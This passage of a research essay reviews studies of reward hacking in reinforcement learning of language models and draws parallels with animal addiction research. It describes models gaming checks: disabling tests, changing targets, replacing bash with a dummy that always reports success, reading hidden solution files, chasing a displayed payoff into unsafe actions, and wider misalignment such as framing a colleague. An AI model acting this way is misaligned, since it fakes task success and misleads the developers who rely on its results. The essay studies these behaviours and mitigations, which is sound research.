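MacDiarmid and colleagues treat diverse safety training and preventing the hacks as separate remedies for misalignment, so their result is not evidence that such training reduces hacking. A third remedy, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, stopped the misalignment from spreading even though the model still learned to hack. A model can therefore behave better in general while exploiting loopholes just as often.

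In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models on public programming problems with three planted loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most settings.

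Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. In the most misaligned runs of this version, the models misbehaved in about 4 to 6% of cases, averaged across the tests. Other runs, in which models learned about the loopholes from documents, averaged as much as 12.8%, mostly because of one test that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague.

The replication by Golechha and colleagues supports treating hacking and misalignment as separate problems, since a model can hack heavily with little sign of wider misbehaviour. They varied the prompts, how the models learned about the loopholes, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so their results don't show whether more varied safety training helps.

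### More tasks can bring more loopholes

A developer may add a task that they believe is clean but that has a loophole. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. Three advanced models, prompted to look for hacks, found them in 409 of the tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks could be hacked.

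If 22% of such tasks have a loophole, a developer who added ten at random would have about a 92% chance of including at least one that does. An agent in training may not find every loophole, because nobody tells it to look. But it makes many attempts, and training can reinforce a hack after a single success.

Each new kind of task may also need its own way of assigning reward, and that method can have weaknesses. The office tasks in *Maco-RL* relied partly on an AI grader that was too lenient about invalid commands. One attempt earned full reward even though the software rejected 90 of its commands over 144 turns. Training on the office tasks collapsed three times before the researchers made the rules strict enough.

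An agent trained on many different loopholes may learn to look for new ones. Khursheed and colleagues took their hackable coding tasks from a larger collection, which its creators had used earlier in 2026 to train two bigger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. The creators had varied the loopholes so that no memorised trick would work everywhere. GPT-OSS still hacked one environment by replacing bash, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always reported success.

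Both models learned to hack reliably, and they also attempted hacks more often on unfamiliar tasks, especially those that resembled the training tasks. On other tasks, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. The researchers found essentially no wider misalignment. They concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward, but they suspect that a greater variety of training tasks might have produced a more general drive.

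*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, measured how well hacking carries over from one type of exploit to another. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen3 32B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%.

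The same group had already tried to use reinforcement learning to teach two smaller Qwen3 models to hack. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another.

Another possible reason comes from the extended two-option model. If the 26 types were equally common, each would work on only about 4% of the problems. A model that tried the same exploit everywhere would nearly always fail, so honest work would get more reward. Wong and colleagues' smaller Qwen3 model had one loophole that worked on every problem, and it learned to hack in all ten runs on hard problems. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but variety may slow hacking more when it stops any one exploit from working everywhere than when it adds unrelated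 clean tasks.

### Does a more capable agent hack more?

Training on more kinds of task tends to make an agent more capable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model trained with four versions of the software that connects it to its tools. Its average score on coding tasks rose from about 50% to 66% with three other versions that it hadn't used in training. An agent that can adapt to new tools might also adapt its exploits to new tasks.

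*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that greater capability can make hacking worse. The researchers built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger models or training for longer. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the real task. In some cases, a small increase in capability caused a sudden change in behaviour and a sharp fall in performance on the real task.

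In most of the programming experiments, by contrast, a hack earned no more reward than an honest success, so getting better at the task made hacking less attractive. A broad mix of tasks probably includes some where greater capability reduces hacking and others where it increases it.

### What developers do instead

Xiaomi trained its models on a broad mixture of tasks but didn't rely on that variety to prevent reward hacking. Coding made up 68% of the mixture, and the rest covered design, general tool use, cybersecurity and following long contexts. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each.

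Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi collected examples of its models hacking, rewrote them to show the model identifying and correcting its mistake, and trained on the corrected versions. It also stripped the coding environments of build logs, cached files and later versions of the code that could reveal a solution, and blocked network access.

Xiaomi then had a "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for exploits. The agent found many that the company hadn't seen during training and had missed in its cleaning. Each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses, and the company repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit.

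During training, Xiaomi continued to audit the models' work, and an AI grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The share of attempts that the grader confirmed as hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but this excludes any hacks it missed. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of variety, because Xiaomi had closed the loopholes it knew about and stopped rewarding the hacks it caught.

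Even when a grader catches every hack, training may not discourage hacking unless some honest attempts earn reward. For most of its coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* starts from an advantage equal to an attempt's reward minus its group's average. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, three pass honestly, one passes by hacking, and the rest fail. If the hack earns the full reward of 1, its advantage is +0.75. If the grader sets its reward to zero, its advantage is about −0.19, and training discourages it. But if no honest attempt passes, setting the hack's reward to zero leaves every reward in the group at zero. The hack's advantage is then zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

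Other developers combine similar methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing leaked solutions, checking the agent's code in a separate environment and giving zero reward to hacks that an AI judge detects. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) leaves confirmed hacks out of training, which avoids reinforcing them but doesn't penalise them.

Cleaning a large collection of tasks takes sustained work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports checking environments before training and still making 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. Several public collections leaked answers. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and the MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions on a separate branch of the version history. It is unclear whether Xiaomi's hack agent had cleared that environment.

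These practices suggest that developers see a wide mix of tasks mainly as a way to make models more capable, and think it makes preventing hacks more work. They aren't evidence that clean tasks don't reduce hacking, since a developer has good reason to close a loophole even if other tasks would make the agent somewhat less likely to use it.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies varied the number of clean environments while keeping the loophole the same. Khursheed and colleagues came close by training models on hackable tasks with and without added questions about the constitution, but they tried only one amount of added questions, and the questions were nothing like the coding tasks. The CoinRun experiment varied the share of altered levels, but those levels removed the reward for going right, and a clean task can't remove the reward for exploiting a loophole in another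 task.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) varied the mixture at an earlier stage of training. The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole, and only two learned to exploit it. They then trained models that hadn't learned the hack to imitate about 15,600 examples from another model, before the same kind of reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of the examples (1.2%) showed hacking, but they strongly influenced what the models learned afterwards.

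In a further test, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and replaced 5, 10 or 20% of the clean ones with hacks. A test of clean environments needs this kind of control, but the clean examples here were finished solutions for the model to copy, not tasks on which it could earn reward. The main result also suggests that widening a training mix with another model's work is risky, because a few hacks among thousands of honest solutions can be enough to make the model start hacking.

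A direct test would give every model the same number of attempts at the same hackable tasks, but vary the number of clean tasks added, from none to many. Some of the clean tasks should look just like the hackable ones, and others should be easy to tell apart. If the extended two-option model is right, the agent will hack less only when the added clean tasks are ones it can solve and can't distinguish from the hackable ones. If a general habit of honesty also carries over between tasks, the easily distinguished ones should reduce hacking too.

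## What happens when the alternative comes late or is taken away?

An alternative reward can still reduce drug taking in animals that have used a drug heavily, but some keep taking the drug, and drug seeking often returns when the alternative disappears. The order of experience matters for language models too. In one experiment, two models that had copied a few examples of cheating went on to hack almost every time, although honest solutions earned the same reward. Learning theory suggests that later training on tasks without a loophole can make hacking rare, but hacking will come back if the loophole returns.

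### Better housing after drug taking has begun

Rat Park's colony rats lived in the colony before their 57 days on morphine solution began, so the experiment couldn't show whether better housing helps an animal that already takes a drug. In *Reversal of cocaine addiction by environmental enrichment* (2008), researchers gave mice cocaine first and only then moved them to enriched cages.

Thirty days of enrichment eliminated two lasting effects of cocaine. The first was sensitization, in which an animal reacts more strongly to a drug after repeated doses. The second was conditioned place preference, in which it spends more time in a place where it has received the drug. Enrichment also stopped a fresh dose of cocaine from bringing the place preference back.

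Neither test lets an animal decide whether to take the drug. *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Cocaine Seeking and Reinstatement Induced by Cues and Stress* followed up by testing rats that had injected themselves with cocaine. Late enrichment reduced their drug seeking, including relapse set off by stress or drug-related cues. It didn't reduce relapse set off by cocaine itself, so the protection the mice showed against a fresh dose was absent in this harder test.

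Late enrichment also helps rats give up heroin. Barrera, Timken and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental enrichment facilitates electric barrier induced heroin abstinence after incubation of craving*, trained male and female rats to inject themselves, then left them without the drug for 3 or 21 days. They then moved some rats permanently to enriched housing and others to new standard cages. Three days later the rats could take heroin again, but with an electrified barrier next to the lever. The researchers raised the current every day until each rat stopped. Enriched rats of both sexes stopped in fewer sessions, after both the 3-day and the 21-day break. Since the other rats also changed cages, the move alone doesn't explain the difference.

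Heroin remained available throughout, much like a loophole that stays open, but the barrier made the drug steadily harder to get. The experiment therefore shows that enrichment helps rats quit under pressure, but it does not show that they would quit without that pressure.

Competing rewards may not explain why late enrichment works. In *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior*, rats with a history of cocaine use had intermittent access to sucrose during 30 days without the drug, and drank it eagerly. In a six-hour test afterwards, they sought cocaine as much as rats that had been given only water. The researchers concluded that alternative rewards can't fully explain the benefits of enrichment. The result fits the finding that rats choose a drug more often when they can get saccharin after the session.

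### Sucrose, shocks and a long cocaine history

Pelloux and colleagues offered rats sucrose alongside cocaine after the rats had already learned to take the drug. To get a dose, a rat pressed a "seeking" lever until an unpredictable time had passed, two minutes on average. A second lever then appeared, and one press on it delivered the cocaine.

In the main experiment, 105 rats had either one hour or six hours of access to cocaine a day for about two weeks. The six-hour rats took more and more cocaine. Sixty-eight of the rats could then also earn sucrose by poking their noses into a recess. The experiment ended with eight punishment sessions, in which half of the attempts to get cocaine led to a foot shock and no drug.

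The rats with the longer cocaine history cut back less than the others when they had no sucrose, but the two groups cut back equally when sucrose was available. So on average, an alternative introduced late cancelled the effect of a longer history with the drug.

The averages don't show that a minority of rats kept pressing the cocaine-seeking lever more than 100 times a session despite the shocks. Such rats were more common after six-hour access. Sucrose made no difference to how common they were, even though they worked for it as much as the other rats did. Some subgroups in this analysis had as few as three rats, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from sucrose.

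In a separate experiment with newly trained rats, those that could get either sucrose or cocaine still took the cocaine almost every time they had earned the chance. They switched mainly to sucrose only when taking the cocaine could bring a shock.

The effect of a penalty for hacking can also depend on whether the model has an alternative. Under GRPO, a reward of zero discourages a hack only if another attempt at the same problem earns more than zero.

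### When the alternative disappears

Losing good surroundings may be worse than never having had them. In *Loss of environmental enrichment increases vulnerability to cocaine addiction*, Nader, Chauvet and colleagues (2012) moved mice from enriched cages to standard ones. The mice lost the protection that enrichment had given them, and cocaine became more rewarding. They also showed signs of distress. Antalarmin, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in stress, eliminated the increase in cocaine's appeal.

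Animals can also relapse after losing a single reward. Resurgence is the return of an old behaviour when the reward for the behaviour that replaced it stops. In *Loss of Alternative Non-Drug Reinforcement Induces Relapse of Cocaine-Seeking in Rats*, Quick, Pyszczynski and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press a lever for cocaine. They then stopped the cocaine and gave the rats food pellets for poking their noses into a hole. Once the rats had almost stopped pressing the lever, the researchers stopped the pellets too. The rats went back to pressing the lever, although it still delivered nothing. This didn't happen in rats given a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor.

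Frye, Rung and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous nicotine exposure does not affect resurgence of alcohol seeking in rats*, did much the same with alcohol and 12 male rats:

| Phase | Alcohol lever | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A sip of 20% alcohol for every 10 presses on average | Absent |
| Alternative reward, 10 days | Nothing | A chocolate pellet for every 4 pulls on average |
| Test, 3 sessions | Nothing | Nothing |

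The rats pressed the alcohol lever less while they could earn chocolate and more again when the chocolate stopped. Half the rats received a constant supply of nicotine, which made no difference, though with six rats in each group only a large effect would have been visible. Every rat lost the chocolate at the same point, so no group kept it for comparison.

In both experiments, the drug stopped when the alternative began. This is like a developer closing a loophole and rewarding honest work instead, rather than adding a reward for honest work while the loophole stays open. If the old behaviour later returns, rewarding the new behaviour has suppressed the old one without erasing it.

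People in contingency management lose their alternative when the payments end, and most of the benefit then fades. Pelloux and colleagues call contingency management the most effective psychosocial treatment for cocaine addiction in people who are likely to achieve abstinence, but they add that it doesn't always work long-term and that some patients don't respond at all.

This relapse is easier to explain than the rats', because the rats went back to a lever that gave them nothing. A patient whose vouchers stop can still buy the drug, so the drug becomes the better option again.

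The closest machine equivalent so far is training on easy problems first, which Deng and colleagues tested. Reward for honest solutions becomes scarcer as the problems get harder, and hacking began earlier than with many other orderings of the problems.

### A few examples of cheating before training

A hack can also come before a model has had any reward for honest work. *Countdown-Code* tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 25. The problem is in one file and the test in another, and the model can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by making the test accept any answer.

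OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for the models to imitate, and it occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, a common way to clean training data. This left in cheats that had passed, which made up 1.2% of the final set.

The models still hardly ever hacked after imitating these examples, but that changed within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned the hack through reinforcement learning alone, reached hack rates of 80 to 90% during training and over 96% in a final test. Qwen2.5-7B always gave its most likely answer in that test. With ordinary random sampling, it hacked 85% of the time.

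The result doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero with the same examples. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

Honest solutions earned the same reward as hacks throughout the reinforcement learning, so the models always had an alternative to hacking. Some stopped using correct solutions they had already been finding. In the two-option model of training, even a small rise in the starting hack rate makes hacking take over much sooner, which helps explain how so few examples could matter.

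The share of cheats among 2,000 examples affected the two models differently. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19%, and with 10 or 20% it reached roughly 45 to 52%. Llama 3.2 3B ended up at around 80% with any of the three shares, but it got there sooner when the share was larger.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. After seeing the examples, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B always changed the target instead when it learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone.

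Imitating honest solutions before reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to hack, even if some of the examples it imitates are cheats. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time when it had first imitated 1,900 honest solutions and 100 cheats. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison needs repeating under matched conditions.

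### One hack leads to another

Models can also start hacking within a single session, without any training. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The solution was in a hidden file, and the models had a full memory of the earlier games. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this 20 times. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found and used the file. After a first hack, they almost always hacked again.

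The comparison overstates how much one hack causes the next. Suppose half of all runs hack in every game and the other half never do. The overall hack rate would be 50% and the rate after a first hack would be 100%, even though no hack made another more likely. Fixed differences between runs can't be the whole explanation, because many runs began honestly and started hacking partway through.

A model that has opened the file also knows where it is, which makes the next hack much easier. This could account for most of the effect. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in the ten-game runs, but both always did when a prompt gave the file's location, even though they had not hacked before. One could separate the two explanations by telling a fresh copy of a model where the file is, without showing it any earlier hacks. If it hacked as often as a model that had hacked before, knowing the location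 would be enough to explain the repetition.

### Following a displayed payoff

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that could see a running measure of their own payoff, such as a bank balance or a company's performance dashboard. They trained the models in MoneyWorld, a simulated setting that rewarded models for following the display. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they hadn't been trained on. When the researchers changed what the display rewarded, the models changed their behavior to match. Models that had never seen a display stayed honest.

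The training tasks were about money, not safety. Yet the trained models, which otherwise always chose the safe action, took an unsafe one when a dashboard rewarded it. When Che and Wu hid the dashboard, the models went back to the safe choice. Models of different sizes and families behaved the same way.

Hiding the display is an easy fix where it is possible, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned. A developer who tested the model without the display would see only safe choices. The display triggers the learned behavior, like the light and tone that set off drug seeking in a rat.

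### What "addictive" means in each case

Roth and colleagues and Che and Wu both use the language of addiction, but they describe different kinds of change. In the Wordle games, the only change was in the context window, the text that a model takes into account when it responds. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. When a user starts a new conversation, the record of earlier hacks is gone and the model is exactly as likely to hack as it was at the start.

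In MoneyWorld and *Countdown-Code*, training changed the weights, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove the learned tendency. It remains until further training alters it, even when the model's current situation doesn't trigger it.

Drugs change an animal's brain, and the animal can't go back to an earlier copy of itself. In *The Impact of Heroin Self-Administration and Environmental Enrichment on Ventral Tegmental CRF1*, Galaj, Barrera and colleagues (2023) found that in rats that had taken heroin for 15 days, cells in part of the brain's reward system produced more of the genetic message for a stress receptor. Injecting antalarmin, which blocks that receptor, into the same area reduced heroin taking in other rats but not their work for food, which suggests that the receptor matters for the drug in particular.

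Fifteen days of enrichment after the heroin didn't reverse this change. With only four rats in each group, a partial reversal could have gone unnoticed. But the same laboratory had found earlier that 15 days of enrichment could improve rats' behaviour. Galaj and colleagues discuss the possibility that enrichment compensates for the effects of stress on the brain without undoing them. If so, a rat can behave better while remaining vulnerable, as a MoneyWorld model does when its display is hidden.

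Addiction in people also involves continuing despite harm. Some of Pelloux and colleagues' rats did this, seeking cocaine even after repeated shocks. The word fits the hacking models much less well, because hacking still worked for them. Reading the solution file won the game, and disabling the test earned the reward. A model would be a closer match if it kept hacking long after hacking had stopped earning reward, while honest work earned plenty.

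### Can later training remove a hack?

Suppose a developer discovers that a model has learned to hack and retrains it only on clean tasks. In the extended two-option model, the share of tasks with a loophole is then zero. With a hack rate of e and an honest success rate of s, the log-odds of hacking change at:

rate of growth = −2e(1 − e)s

The rate is negative, so hacking declines, and it declines faster when the model can solve more of the tasks. If the loophole later reopens, hacking grows again at the earlier rate of 2e(1 − e)(1 − s). The table shows how long each stage takes, with the learning rate as the unit of time:

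| Honest success rate | Fall from 50% to 1% on clean tasks | Return to 50% after the loophole reopens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 270 | 68 |
| 50% | 108 | 108 |
| 80% | 68 | 270 |

Retraining on tasks that the model can mostly solve removes hacking quickly and makes it slow to return. On tasks that the model mostly fails, retraining takes four times as long to remove hacking as hacking takes to return. The hack rate never reaches zero. The factor e slows the decline as hacks become rarer, because training can discourage a hack only when the model tries it. At a 50% success rate, getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about 905 units, over eight times as long as getting from 50% to 1%.

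A model that hacks nearly all the time is also hard to start retraining, because most groups of its attempts include no honest one. On a clean task, every attempt in such a group fails, so GRPO has no difference in reward to train on. The developer might first need to train the model to imitate honest solutions, as Xiaomi did with corrected examples of its models' hacks.

Making the tasks easier while leaving the loophole open is a weaker remedy. In the two-option model, it only slows the growth of a hack that earns the same reward as solving the task. In the three-action model, the behaviour that is already more common has the advantage. Easier tasks that delay hacking at the start of training may therefore do little for a model that already hacks.

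The two-option model does not predict the resurgence seen in rats. In the model, if the loophole stays closed, making honest work harder slows the decline of hacking but never reverses it, whereas the rats returned to a lever that gave them nothing. But a language model can learn to behave differently in different situations. It might learn to work honestly while that is going well and to cheat when it gets stuck, which is how o4-mini behaved when it wrote the examples for *Countdown-Code*. Retraining on solvable tasks would hardly change this behavior, because the model would rarely get stuck. Hacking could then reappear as soon as the tasks became harder.

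Researchers could test this directly by training a model until it hacks reliably, then retraining one copy on clean tasks it can solve, another on clean tasks it mostly can't, and a third on easier tasks with the loophole still open. They would then measure hacking with the loophole open for every copy, first with the weights frozen and again as training continues. If a copy hacks straight away, it never lost the tendency. If it hacks only after more training, the retraining removed the tendency but didn't stop the model from learning it again.
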